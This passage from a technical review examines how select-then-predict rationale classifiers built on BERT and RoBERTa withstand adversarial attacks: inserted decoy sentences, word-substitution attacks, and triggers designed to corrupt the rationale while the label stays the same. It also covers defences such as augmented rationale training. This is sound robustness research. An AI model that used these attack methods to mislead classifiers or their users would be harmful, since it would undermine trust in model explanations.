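Chen and colleagues tested this on Hotel by inserting "My car is ___" with different adjectives and checking whether VIB kept the adjective. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. On Beer, where the sentence was "The tea is ___", VIB kept "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. They conclude that the selecting models failed on Hotel because the models could not ignore task-related adjectives.

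This is probably part of the answer, but another of their results suggests it is incomplete. They also attacked Beer with "The carpet looks really ugly" and "The carpet looks really beautiful". These adjectives are about appearance, so a beer-appearance selector should be as likely to select them as a hotel-cleanliness selector is to select "dirty". VIB fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, a larger drop than with the standard attack, but the full-context model fell to 61.6%, so a task-related adjective was not enough to make VIB do worse than the full-context model.

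The difference may come from vocabulary. Reviewers describe a beer's appearance in many ways, including its colour, head and clarity, but they tend to describe a hotel's cleanliness with a few words such as "clean" and "dirty". A hotel selector can do well in training by selecting those words, regardless of what they describe. This is speculation, and testing it would require measuring how varied the evidence is in each dataset.

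### Did the selectors recognise irrelevant text?

The filtering argument from the previous section assumes that a selector can tell evidence from irrelevant text. The capture figures suggest that VIB was not very good at this. A selector choosing at random would keep inserted text about as often as any other text, at a rate equal to its quota. VIB kept inserted text considerably more often than that:

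| Dataset | Quota | Inserted text kept | Full-context drop | Expected VIB drop | Actual VIB drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 20% | 35.8% | 7.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Beer | 10% | 20.5% | 34.3 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Hotel | 15% | 98.5% | 20.2 | 19.9 | 34.8 |

The second column of percentages refers to whole sentences for MultiRC and to the adjective for the reviews, using the "horrible"/"fabulous" and "dirty"/"clean" tests. The expected drop is a rough calculation that multiplies the full-context model's drop by the share of attacks the selector keeps. It assumes that an attack does nothing if the selector discards it, and does as much damage as it would to the full-context model if the selector keeps it.

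On MultiRC and Beer, this simple rule comes within about a point of the actual result. Filtering worked there in that most attacks never reached the predictor. But the selector kept inserted text about twice as often as random selection would on both datasets, so the protection came from keeping very little text of any kind. The crafted sentences are designed to look relevant, so it isn't surprising that they rank above an average sentence or word.

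On Hotel, the actual drop is much larger than the expected one, even though the expected figure uses the most damaging adjectives. When an attack reached VIB's predictor, it must have done more harm than it did to the full-context model, which is the risk of a short rationale described in the previous section.

A review that one of the selecting models misclassified shows how this can happen. The guest praises the location, the breakfast and the staff, and says the room "was clean and very well equipped". With "My car is very filthy" inserted at the start, the model labelled the review negative. The only direct remark about cleanliness in the original is the word "clean". A predictor that receives "clean" and "filthy" without the nouns has no information about which one applies to the hotel. A full-context model can also use the word "car" and several other favourable remarks.

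### The position of the inserted sentence

In the results table, VIB's 56.5 F1 on SQuAD is the average of two very different scores. VIB fell from 77.1 to 40.9 with the crafted sentence at the start of the passage, but only to 72.1 with it at the end. An attacker who can choose where to put the sentence would choose the start, so 40.9 is the better measure of VIB's robustness on SQuAD.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned a positional bias from the training data. If the useful sentences tend to come early in the training passages, a selector can learn to favour early sentences whatever their content. The capture rates on FEVER and MultiRC support this, because all the models that mark evidence became less likely to select the inserted sentence as it moved from the start of the passage towards the end.

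However, the effect on accuracy varies by dataset, and a higher capture rate at the start doesn't always lead to more wrong labels. Chen and colleagues say that attacks at the start were also more harmful on FEVER, but VIB's accuracy on that dataset was 83.0% with the inserted sentence at the start, slightly above its average of 82.6% across the two positions.

Zhang and colleagues found that position had the opposite effect in their own attack, which inserts short strings of words to disrupt the rationale. On MultiRC and a set of film reviews, strings near the end were more effective. The researchers attribute this to the evidence usually being near the end in those datasets, and describe the result as consistent with the earlier study. Position mattered in both studies, but the more vulnerable end of a MultiRC passage differed. The studies also measured different things, as Zhang and colleagues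 looked for changes in the rationale while the label stayed the same. Anyone testing a selecting model should probably try several positions and report the worst result.

### Later evidence

The closest thing to a replication is a small comparison in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own SPECTRA model on Beer and attacked it with the handwritten sentences from the 2022 study. Accuracy fell from 91.07% to 76.92%, or about 14 points, compared with 5.7 in the original. As on Hotel, accuracy fell substantially even though the attack capture rate was low (14.9%) and gold-rationale F1 hardly changed (38.3 to 37.0).

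A drop of 14 points is still much smaller than the 34.3 points the full-context model lost in the original study, so the direction of the Beer result may well hold. But the comparison did not include a full-context model under the same conditions, and the training set-up differed. For example, when Zhang and colleagues used BERT, they froze its first ten layers. The difference between 5.7 and 14 points mainly shows that results for the same method on the same dataset can vary a lot with training details.

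No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on a newer model. Newer full-context models still seem to have the weakness that selectors are supposed to fix. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested language models on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding four misleading paragraphs lowered the F1 score of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by 14 points. All the other models tested also got significantly worse, and changing the prompting method didn't remove the problem.

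*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) studied a recent classifier that reads its input once and returns a decision. Its accuracy was 57% when 800 tokens of encyclopedic text were added to the evidence, and 42% when the same amount of text came from other classification tasks. As in the 2022 experiments, text that resembled the model's usual evidence lowered accuracy more than unrelated text did. But here even the unrelated text lowered accuracy substantially, perhaps because it was much longer than a single Wikipedia sentence.

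A selector might help more against long stretches of irrelevant text than it did against one sentence, because it would have more to remove. But a selector that keeps a fixed percentage of its input would also keep more text as the input grew. If an attacker adds 800 tokens to a 200-token text, a selector that keeps 20% will pass on 200 tokens instead of 40, and the original text may not contain enough genuine evidence to fill the extra 160.

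## Does training the selector to ignore attacks help?

A selector can learn to discard inserted sentences if its training examples include sentences it should discard. VIB and SPECTRA were trained only on unmodified text, so they never had to reject an inserted sentence. Researchers have tried three kinds of extra supervision: marking the sentences that people regard as evidence, inserting random sentences for the selector to reject, and inserting the attack itself. Marking evidence improved accuracy on clean text but did little for accuracy under attack. Training with inserted sentences removed most of the drop in accuracy under attack in several tests, although only against one family of attack. The experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use BERT or its 2019 successor RoBERTa, both tiny by current standards.

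### Human rationales

Chen and colleagues trained a second version of VIB, called VIB-sup, to select the sentences that people had marked as evidence. SQuAD has no such marks, so they used the sentence that contains the answer. VIB-sup minimises VIB's loss plus

γ Σⱼ −zⱼ* log pⱼ.

Here zⱼ* is 1 if sentence j is marked as evidence and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping it, and γ is the term's weight. A marked sentence adds 0.11γ to the loss if its probability is 0.9 and 2.3γ if its probability is 0.1. An unmarked sentence adds nothing, so the term trains the selector to keep marked sentences but doesn't train it to reject unmarked ones. VIB-sup keeps the same share of the text as VIB.

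The table gives the score on clean text, the score under attack and the drop, as in the previous section. The last column is the F1 score for agreement with the marked evidence on clean text.

| Dataset | VIB | VIB-sup | Agreement, VIB / VIB-sup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) | 36.9 / 50.6 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) | 15.8 / 36.1 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 86.5 → 56.5 (30.0) | 86.2 / 99.5 |

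VIB-sup agrees with people much more, but its drop is larger on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that human rationales do not guarantee better robustness and warn that selectors may overfit to them.

However, VIB-sup's accuracy drops more under attack mostly because human rationales made it more accurate than VIB on clean text. Under attack, the two models score the same on SQuAD and almost the same on MultiRC. On FEVER, VIB-sup scores 2.4 points higher than VIB on clean text and 1.2 points lower under attack, so it is more accurate overall unless more than two-thirds of inputs are attacks.

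The advantage probably disappeared because VIB-sup selects the attack more often. Its attack capture rate on MultiRC was 58.7%, compared with 35.8% for VIB. On FEVER, with the attack at the start of the passage, the rates were 88% and 56%. People mark sentences that bear on the claim, and the inserted sentence is an edited copy of the claim. A selector can match most human marks by looking for sentences that resemble the claim, but it will then pick the inserted sentence too.

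Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, found the same pattern with a different selecting model. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who attacked rationales in 2024.) Selectors trained on human rationales alone kept between 60% and 92% of the words in the inserted sentences, but only 8% to 18% of the other words. Under attack, models using these selectors were 1.8 and 2.7 points more accurate than a full-context model in two tests, and 1.6 and 2.2 points less accurate in two others.

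A different source of supervision did better on one dataset. In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used a separate model to judge whether each sentence of a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The selector learned to keep the supporting sentences when the correct label was "supports" and the contradicting ones when it was "refutes". Tuning the separate model required human rationales for only 10% of the examples.

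They then put a decoy at the start of each passage. The decoy is again an edited copy of the claim that neither supports nor contradicts it. The table shows the drop in each model's F1 score as a percentage of its original score.

| Model | FEVER loss | FEVER capture rate | MultiRC loss | MultiRC capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context | 11.2% | – | 29.6% | – |
| Selector, all human rationales | 10.8% | 54.6% | 14.3% | 68.3% |
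| VIB-type selector, 25% of human rationales | 12.0% | 100% | 4.9% | 93.0% |
| Selector, support/contradict signal | 7.8% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 67.2% |

On FEVER, the selector trained on human rationales barely improved on the full-context model, and the support/contradict signal gave the lowest capture rate and the smallest loss. On MultiRC, the model with the smallest loss selected the decoy 93% of the time. A high capture rate therefore doesn't always mean a large loss, perhaps because the predictor can often predict correctly despite a decoy if it also receives the genuine evidence.

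### Random distractors

Chen and colleagues also tried training the selector to reject irrelevant text, which they call *augmented rationale training*, or ART. It works as follows:

1. Draw two sentences at random from a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Insert them into a training passage at random, leaving the correct label unchanged.
3. Record which two sentences are the intruders.
4. Train the model as usual, with an extra loss term that penalises the selector for giving the intruders a high probability.

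The procedure inserts only two sentences because BERT accepts a limited amount of text. These sentences are unrelated to the claim and the passage, and the procedure requires no knowledge of the attack.

They applied ART to VIB, VIB-sup and a full-context model called FC-sup, which learns to mark evidence as a second task but still predicts the label from the entire input.

| Model | FEVER | FEVER with ART | MultiRC | MultiRC with ART |
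|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 87.6 → 87.0 (0.6) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 65.8 → 65.5 (0.3) |
| VIB-sup | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) | 90.0 → 86.1 (3.9) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) | 70.3 → 65.7 (4.6) |
| FC-sup | 91.9 → 77.1 (14.8) | 91.8 → 78.7 (13.1) | 71.5 → 64.0 (7.5) | 69.3 → 64.8 (4.5) |

(The paper's ART table prints 4.2 and 0.7 as VIB's original drops, but the scores beside them and the main results table give 5.2 and 1.8.)

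On FEVER, ART almost eliminated VIB's drop but lowered its score on clean text by 0.2 points. The gains on MultiRC are about two points or less, and the test set is small enough that chance could account for part of them.

FC-sup is a useful comparison because it was trained with the same distractors and tags. On FEVER, ART raised FC-sup's accuracy under attack by 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 for VIB and 4.7 for VIB-sup. Learning to recognise irrelevant sentences seems to help much more when the model removes them from the predictor's input. This supports the filtering explanation, although FC-sup also differs in having one BERT instead of two.

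It is surprising that ART works against crafted decoys, because a selector could learn to reject random Wikipedia sentences, which did little harm as attacks, without learning anything about sentences that imitate the claim. ART may train the selector to detect sentences that don't belong in their passage, such as one about "Carey Hayes" in an article about the Silver Surfer. If so, an attacker could get around ART by writing irrelevant sentences about the passage's own subject. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They report ART results only for FEVER and MultiRC, so it is unclear whether ART would help on the hotel reviews, where the selector picks single words and the harmful word, "filthy", fits naturally in a review.

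### Does better selection explain the gain from ART?

Chen and colleagues inserted the attack at the start of each FEVER passage, then sorted the attacked inputs into four cases by whether VIB's rationale included the marked evidence and whether it included the attack.

| Rationale includes | Share before ART | Accuracy before ART | Share after ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and attack | 34% | 83.3% | 6.0% |
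| Evidence, no attack | 32% | 91.1% | 65.4% |
| Attack, no evidence | 22% | 73.6% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | 25.4% |

Before ART, the overall accuracy was the average of the four accuracies, weighted by their shares:

0.34 × 83.3 + 0.32 × 91.1 + 0.22 × 73.6 + 0.12 × 77.7 = 83.0.

Suppose that ART changed only how often each case occurs, and that accuracy within each case stayed the same. The new accuracy would then be

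0.060 × 83.3 + 0.654 × 91.1 + 0.032 × 73.6 + 0.254 × 77.7 = 86.7.

The measured accuracy after ART was 87.0%, so better selection could account for nearly all of the improvement.

This is not proof, for three reasons. ART retrains the whole model, so the predictor may also have improved. The inputs on which the selector avoided the attack may have been easier to label anyway. If so, getting the selector to avoid the attack on more inputs would not raise accuracy on them to the same level. Finally, the 87.0% is an average over attacks at the start and end of the passage, while the shares come only from attacks at the start.

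The same calculation is less accurate for VIB-sup, predicting 88.1% after ART when the measured figure is 86.1%. Part of the error may come from the "neither" case, whose accuracy is poorly estimated because it covered only 0.4% of VIB-sup's rationales before ART. A more direct test would combine the retrained selector with the original predictor. If accuracy under attack still rose by about four points, the gain would be due to the selector.

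The four cases also show room for improvement. Among rationales without the attack, those that included the marked evidence led to accuracy 13.4 points higher than those that lacked it. Among rationales with the evidence, accuracy was only 7.8 points higher when they avoided the attack. ART cut VIB's attack capture rate from 56% to 9%, but the share of its rationales with the evidence rose only from 66% to 71%.

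### Training on the attack itself

An experimenter who generates attacks for training knows which words belong to the attack. Ordinary adversarial training does not use this information, because it only adds the attacked examples to the training data with their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues tested whether training the selector to discard those words works better.

They used a version of Jia and Liang's attack, in which a program edits the claim or question and inserts the result at a random place in the passage. Their selecting model minimises

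CE(ŷ, y) + λ₁ CE(r̂, r) + λ₂ ‖r̂‖.

CE is cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions. The first term compares the predicted label ŷ with the correct label y, and the second compares the selector's mask r̂ with a target mask r. The last term favours shorter rationales, though the experimenters allowed λ₂ to be zero. As in VIB, mask entries can lie between 0 and 1 during training but must be exactly 0 or 1 at test time. The predictor always receives the claim or question.

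The target mask r can have a 1 for every word outside the attack, or only for the words that people marked as evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared six ways of training:

- a full-context model trained on clean examples;
- a full-context model trained on clean examples plus one attacked copy of each;
- a full-context model trained on clean examples plus ten attacked copies of each;
- a selecting model trained on clean and attacked examples, with all non-attack words as the target;
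- a selecting model trained on clean examples, with human rationales as the target;
- a selecting model trained on clean and attacked examples, with human rationales as the target.

The tables give scores on clean text and under attack. SQuAD has no human rationales here, so two of its cells are empty.

| BERT | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context, clean only | 68.6 → 62.6 | 88.2 → 78.9 | 86.4 → 62.8 |
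| Full-context, one attacked copy | 67.3 → 61.6 | 88.5 → 84.8 | 86.0 → 80.4 |
| Full-context, ten attacked copies | 66.2 → 65.9 | 86.3 → 84.5 | 82.2 → 78.0 |
| Selector, non-attack words | 69.6 → 66.2 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 86.5 → 83.1 |
| Selector, human rationales, clean only | 70.0 → 64.4 | 88.0 → 76.7 | – |
| Selector, human rationales and attacks | 70.5 → 69.4 | 87.5 → 87.5 | – |

| RoBERTa | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
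|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context, clean only | 82.6 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 83.0 | 93.2 → 81.0 |
| Full-context, one attacked copy | 84.4 → 82.9 | 93.2 → 92.7 | 92.9 → 90.4 |
| Full-context, ten attacked copies | 83.5 → 82.1 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 89.9 → 86.9 |
| Selector, non-attack words | 85.2 → 85.1 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 93.3 → 91.4 |
| Selector, human rationales, clean only | 84.0 → 74.9 | 94.1 → 85.7 | – |
| Selector, human rationales and attacks | 85.0 → 82.5 | 93.4 → 93.4 | – |

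The selector that learned to keep all non-attack words scored 10.4 points more under attack than the undefended full-context model, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. It beat adversarial training with one attacked copy by 2.4 points, so adversarial training alone provided about 8 of the 10.4 points.

The selector's average advantage shrinks further, to about 1.6 points, against the better of the two adversarially trained models in each column. For BERT on MultiRC, training with ten attacked copies brought the full-context model within 0.3 points of the selector. Elsewhere, the extra copies mostly made no difference or hurt performance.

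The remaining advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They ran significance tests on MultiRC and FEVER, comparing the best selecting model with the strongest full-context one. Three of the four comparisons were significant, and the exception was RoBERTa on FEVER (p = 0.18).

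The selecting models also have about twice as many parameters as the full-context ones, but a control experiment on SQuAD suggests that their size did not cause the improvement. A BERT selecting model trained without attacked examples scored 62.0 under attack, compared with 62.8 for the full-context model. The second network and the two-stage design helped only when the selector was trained to discard the attack text.

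### Filtering without explaining

The selector trained on non-attack words kept almost all of the original text and removed most of the attack. On MultiRC and FEVER, its rationales contained between 96% and 98% of the original text and at most 6% of the attack. On SQuAD, they contained at least 99% of the original text, and 28% of the attack with BERT or 16% with RoBERTa.

Such a rationale is nearly useless as an explanation because it contains almost the whole passage. A model that passes on 96% of its input also gets hardly any protection from limited capacity, so its advantage over ordinary adversarial training must come mostly from removing the attack.

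Using human rationales together with attacked examples produced much shorter selections, containing 14% to 24% of the original text. On FEVER, accuracy under attack was about the same as with the longer selections. On MultiRC, it was 3.2 points higher for BERT and 2.6 points lower for RoBERTa. A classifier may therefore be able to give a readable rationale and still be robust, but these four results don't show when this happens.

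Zhang and colleagues examined BERT's errors on MultiRC. In one passage, all five of Susan's friends come to her party, and she sends each of them a thank-you card. The question is how many cards Susan sent, and the proposed answer, five, is correct. The attack adds "6 thank-you cards did Helen send". The adversarially trained full-context model wrongly rejected the answer. The selector trained on human rationales and attacks left out the added sentence but also the number of friends, so its predictor rejected the answer too. The selector trained on non-attack words kept the number of friends, and its predictor accepted the answer.

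The selector trained on human rationales and attacks often missed evidence. It recovered only 57.6% of the words that people had marked, compared with 98.6% for the selector that kept nearly everything. When it missed some evidence, the predictor tended to answer "false".

Short selections can also help because the original passage may itself contain misleading text. In another example, the question is who the ancestors of the Gododdin, an ancient people of northern Britain, probably were, and the proposed answer, the Picts, is wrong. The selector trained on non-attack words removed the whole attack, but its predictor still accepted the answer. The selector trained on human rationales and attacks kept part of the attack, but its predictor correctly rejected the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this predictor was helped by the omission of a sentence in the original passage that mentioned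 the Picts.

They also say that keeping nearly everything works better on long passages and on those with a high proportion of marked evidence. The evidence for this is weak. For one of the two groups of errors they compare, the table gives an average length of 360 for human rationales and 357 for the inputs that contain them, which is impossible. The rows and columns may be swapped, in which case the two groups differ by only about three in input length and two in rationale length.

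### Attacks that differ from the training examples

On MultiRC and FEVER, the same program wrote the attacks for training and testing, so a model could score well by learning to recognise the program's style. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this on SQuAD by training on the program's sentences and testing on sentences that people had rewritten and checked.

| BERT on SQuAD (F1) | Clean text | Program's sentences | Rewritten sentences |
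|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context, clean only | 86.4 | 48.7 | 62.8 |
| Full-context, one attacked copy | 86.0 | 93.3 | 80.4 |
| Full-context, ten attacked copies | 82.2 | 95.9 | 78.0 |
| Selector, non-attack words | 86.5 | 88.3 | 83.1 |

The adversarially trained full-context models did better on the program's sentences than on clean text. Zhang and colleagues think these models used the attack as a clue. The program builds each decoy around a false answer that resembles the true one, such as "Michigan Vikings" for "Dallas Cowboys", so a model can tell from the decoy what kind of answer to look for. When people rewrote the sentences, the full-context model trained with ten attacked copies lost 17.9 points, the one trained with a single copy lost 12.9, and the selecting model lost 5.2.

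This is the best evidence that training a selector has an advantage over adversarial training alone. A full-context model can learn to exploit the attacks it trains on, which is a spurious correlation, while a selector that removes them leaves the predictor with less to exploit. But the rewritten sentences still began as the program's output and follow the same plan of changing details in the question. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to this attack and did not test whether the selector would reject an insertion built on a different plan, such as "My car is very filthy" in a hotel review.

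## What if the attacker swaps words or targets the selector?

A selector can delete an inserted sentence, but it cannot restore a word that an attacker has replaced. There is therefore less reason to expect extractive models to resist word substitution than insertion, and very little direct evidence on whether they do. The evidence is better for attacks that target the selector. These attacks can fill the rationale with nonsense while the label stays correct, which suggests that the label sometimes doesn't depend on the rationale as it is meant to.

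### Swaps inside and outside the rationale

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a substitution attack that breeds altered versions of a text and favours those that bring the classifier closest to a wrong label. One example is a two-sentence film review. The reviewer first explains that some of the figures from the real-life story portray themselves, then calls the film "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". The attack on BERT changed "figures" to "numerals" and "portray" to "describes" in the first sentence, and "powerful" to "emphatic" and "dramatic" to "whopping" in the second.

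BERT read the whole review in that test. Suppose instead that a selector had kept only "powerful, naturally dramatic" from the original, so that the swaps in the first sentence fall outside the rationale. If the selector still chooses those three words after the swaps, the predictor receives the same text and gives the same label. Selection protects slightly better against swaps than against insertion, because replacing one word with another doesn't change the length of the review, and so doesn't change the selector's quota. The swaps could still change which words the selector chooses, because it reads the first sentence when it scores the second.

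The swaps in the second sentence are inside the rationale. If the selector chooses the same positions, the predictor receives "emphatic, naturally whopping". If it drops the two altered words, only "naturally" is left. The attack changed 4 of the review's 27 words (15%), but 2 of the 3 words in the rationale.

Filtering could still help against edits to irrelevant details, which sometimes fool full-context models. In one example from *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) changed some names in a favourable review of the 1940 film *The Saint Takes Over* and turned 1940 into 988. A BERT classifier switched from "positive" with 100% confidence to "negative" with 80%, although the review still called the film very enjoyable. A predictor given only that remark would have received the same input before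 and after the edits, so its answer would not have changed.

### AT-BMC predicts the label first

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed three earlier studies of whether attacks change the labels that extractive models predict. Two of the studies insert text, and the third, by Li and colleagues, changes words. Li and colleagues report large gains for their model AT-BMC, which combines adversarial training with a technique for finding where each piece of evidence starts and ends. But these gains are weak evidence about rationale-first classifiers, because AT-BMC predicts the label before it extracts the rationale.

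The training objective shows the order. For an input x with label y and marked evidence e, AT-BMC maximises

log p(y | x) + log p(e | ŷ, x),

where ŷ is the predicted label. The classifying part reads the whole text. The extracting part then receives the text and the predicted label, and marks the words that support it. An altered word can therefore change the label whether or not it ends up in the rationale.

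The adversarial training has two parts. For each training text with human-marked evidence, Li and colleagues made an altered copy by changing names, places and numbers, and by expanding or shortening names. They left the marked evidence alone. They also altered the vectors that represent the words inside the network, adding the following terms to the training loss:

α · max L(f(x + δ), y) + β · max D(f(x + δ), f(x)).

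Here f(x) is the model's predicted probabilities, δ is a small change to the word vectors, and each maximum is over all δ up to a fixed size. L penalises wrong labels. D, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises changes in the predicted probabilities even if the label stays the same. Neither term involves the rationale.

Li and colleagues then ran three substitution attacks on 100 film reviews: TextFooler and PWWS, which swap in near-synonyms, and TextBugger, which also uses misspellings. They compared AT-BMC with ordinary BERT and with an earlier model that, like AT-BMC, predicts a label and then extracts a rationale, but has no adversarial training. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, with the reported attack success rate in brackets.

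| Attack | BERT | Earlier label-first model | AT-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% (98.9%) | 9% (90.2%) | 22% (57.7%) |
| TextBugger | 9% (90.0%) | 31% (67.0%) | 38% (26.9%) |
| PWWS | 3% (96.7%) | 4% (95.7%) | 38% (26.9%) |

The success rates reported for attacks on AT-BMC don't fit its reported clean accuracy of 94%. TextFooler left 22 of the 100 reviews correctly classified and has a reported success rate of 57.7%, which implies that only 52 were correct before the attack ((52 − 22)/52 = 57.7%). The rates for the other two attacks also imply 52. If 94 had been correct, the success rates would be 76.6% for TextFooler and 59.6% for the other two. Either AT-BMC did far worse on these 100 reviews than on the full test set, or someone miscalculated the rates. The widely quoted fall in the success rate "from 96% to 27%" is therefore doubtful. The gain in accuracy under attack, between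 21 and 35 points over BERT, doesn't depend on the success rates.

Extracting rationales might have contributed to the gain by improving the features the two parts share. Results from the earlier label-first model weakly support this. It beat BERT by 22 points under TextBugger and 8 under TextFooler, but by only one under PWWS. Li and colleagues say joint training "seems to" improve robustness, but they attribute AT-BMC's advantage to adversarial training.

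Their ablation, in which they removed parts of the model one at a time, can't settle the question. Removing both kinds of adversarial training had these effects:

| | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0 → 93.1 | 67.7 → 63.9 |
| Agreement with human-marked evidence (F1) | 50.6 → 47.7 | 57.3 → 54.7 |

Adversarial training thus seems to have improved the rationales on clean text by almost three points. But Li and colleagues didn't report attack results for any of the reduced models, and none of those models omitted rationale extraction. A useful test would be to train the same classifier with and without rationale extraction, using adversarial training in both cases, and then attack both versions.

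### Changing the rationale but not the label

Most attacks try to change the label. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues instead tried to change the rationale and leave the label alone. If a classifier labels a beer review correctly but cites a string of commas as its evidence, people may stop trusting it. They looked for a trigger, a set of words to insert into every text in a dataset, that would maximise

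(change in the rationale) − β · (change in the prediction),

where β is a positive weight. They had full access to the trained models. One version of the attack pushed the selector away from its original choices, and the other tried to make it select only the trigger.

The experiments covered five extractive models: the basic two-stage design, VIB, SPECTRA, and two newer designs, FR and DR. In FR, the selector and predictor share one network that reads the text, while DR trains the selector and predictor at different speeds. Each model was trained on five datasets (FEVER, MultiRC, film reviews, beer reviews and hotel reviews), with either BERT or an older recurrent network, and with and without human rationales. Testing every combination against two versions of the attack made 200 tests.

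All five models proved vulnerable. The clearest figures are for SPECTRA on the beer reviews:

| | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Agreement with human-marked words | 38.6 | 26.9 |
| Attack capture rate | – | 51.1% |

The label hardly ever changed, but the selector kept half of each 25-token trigger, or about 13 tokens of nonsense per review. By contrast, the handwritten sentences described earlier lowered SPECTRA's accuracy but barely changed its rationales. An attack can therefore change either the label or the rationale without much affecting the other.

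After the attack, SPECTRA still selected 58% of the words it had selected before, and 83% of those that people had also marked. The label may have survived because the predictor still received most of the useful words, along with a lot of nonsense. The attack also makes this outcome more likely, since its search rejects triggers that disturb the prediction too much. Zhang and colleagues measured the rationales only on texts whose label had stayed the same.

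Neither using BERT instead of the recurrent network nor training on human rationales helped. Models built on BERT chose better rationales before the attack, but they lost more points of agreement and selected more extra text afterwards. Models trained on human rationales also shifted their selections towards meaningless words and triggers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better selectors give the attacker more accurate information about which words will mislead them.

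An attacker may not need access to the target model. Triggers found on one model also disturbed the rationales of other models, although those models' selectors kept less of the trigger.

Adversarial training designed to keep labels stable did not stabilise the rationales. Zhang and colleagues trained the basic model on film reviews and MultiRC, with and without altered copies of the training examples like those used for AT-BMC, and then attacked its rationales. The extra training made no significant difference overall, and the recurrent version did worse on film reviews. This is unsurprising, since a loss that penalises only wrong labels doesn't specify which words the selector should choose. The altered copies also had changed names and numbers, whereas the attack inserted strings of odd words. Training on text with such strings inserted, and penalising the selector for choosing them, would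 be a fairer test of whether adversarial training can protect a rationale.

### Degeneration and spurious selection

Zhang and colleagues trace the unstable rationales to two failures that can arise in training. In *degeneration*, the selector learns to choose meaningless text. An untrained selector chooses words more or less at random, and the predictor can learn to fit these fragments, which trains the selector to keep choosing them. In *spurious selection*, the selector chooses meaningful text that correlates with the label but isn't the reason for it, such as remarks about a beer's smell when the task is to rate its appearance.

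Their attack seems to push models into one failure or the other. Among the beer reviews it affected, the basic model moved towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of cases, and DR moved towards text unrelated to appearance in 48.1%. On FEVER, SPECTRA showed degeneration in 60.7% of affected cases.

The 2025 paper *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* explains how a model can learn such habits from data that contain no misleading pattern. In its example, a beer review describes a "murky, semi-opaque honey" colour and a low head. The selector kept only a full stop, and the predictor correctly answered "positive" from that alone. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

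The mechanism is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain full stops, so that a full stop says nothing about the label. Suppose that an untrained selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Of the 100 rationales with a full stop, 60% now belong to positive reviews, and the predictor starts to treat a full stop as a sign of "positive". The selector can then lower the training loss by keeping full stops in positive reviews and dropping them from negative ones. If the counts move to 90 and 10, a full stop predicts "positive" with 90% accuracy. In symbols, if T is the full stop and g the selector,

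P(positive | T) = 0.5, but P(positive | T, g) = 0.9.

The paper supports this with an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. The researchers trained a selector only to keep about 10% of the text, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on complete reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor also did much worse on new reviews, so some of its success may have come from memorising individual fragments.

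A selector that signals the label through punctuation is itself classifying the whole review. An attacker could then change the predicted label by swapping a word anywhere in the review, even if the rationale leaves that word out.

The paper's proposed remedy adds a third network during training. This network looks for words or punctuation in each text that make the predictor give the wrong label, such as a full stop in a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat them as uninformative by giving each label the same probability. On reviews of beer appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, this raised agreement with human-marked words from 48.8 to 57.8 and clean accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%.

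The paper also reports an "attack success rate", which measures how often an attacking network can make the predictor choose the wrong label by selecting words from the original review. These words go directly to the predictor, bypassing the ordinary selector, and the review is not edited, so the rate doesn't measure resistance to edited text. Without the remedy, the attack usually succeeded. With it, the success rate was around 50%, about what guessing would give, which shows that the predictor had largely stopped relying on meaningless patterns. The main experiments did not test whether the remedy helps against inserted triggers or swapped words, although a predictor that ignores punctuation should at least make the selector less likely to choose it.

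### Do word swaps still fool classifiers in 2026?

Word substitution remains very effective against older classifiers. The attack by Singh and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, but it changed about a fifth of the words to do so. On news articles, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 73.2%. Their other targets were even older networks, so these results don't show how well the attack works on current language models.

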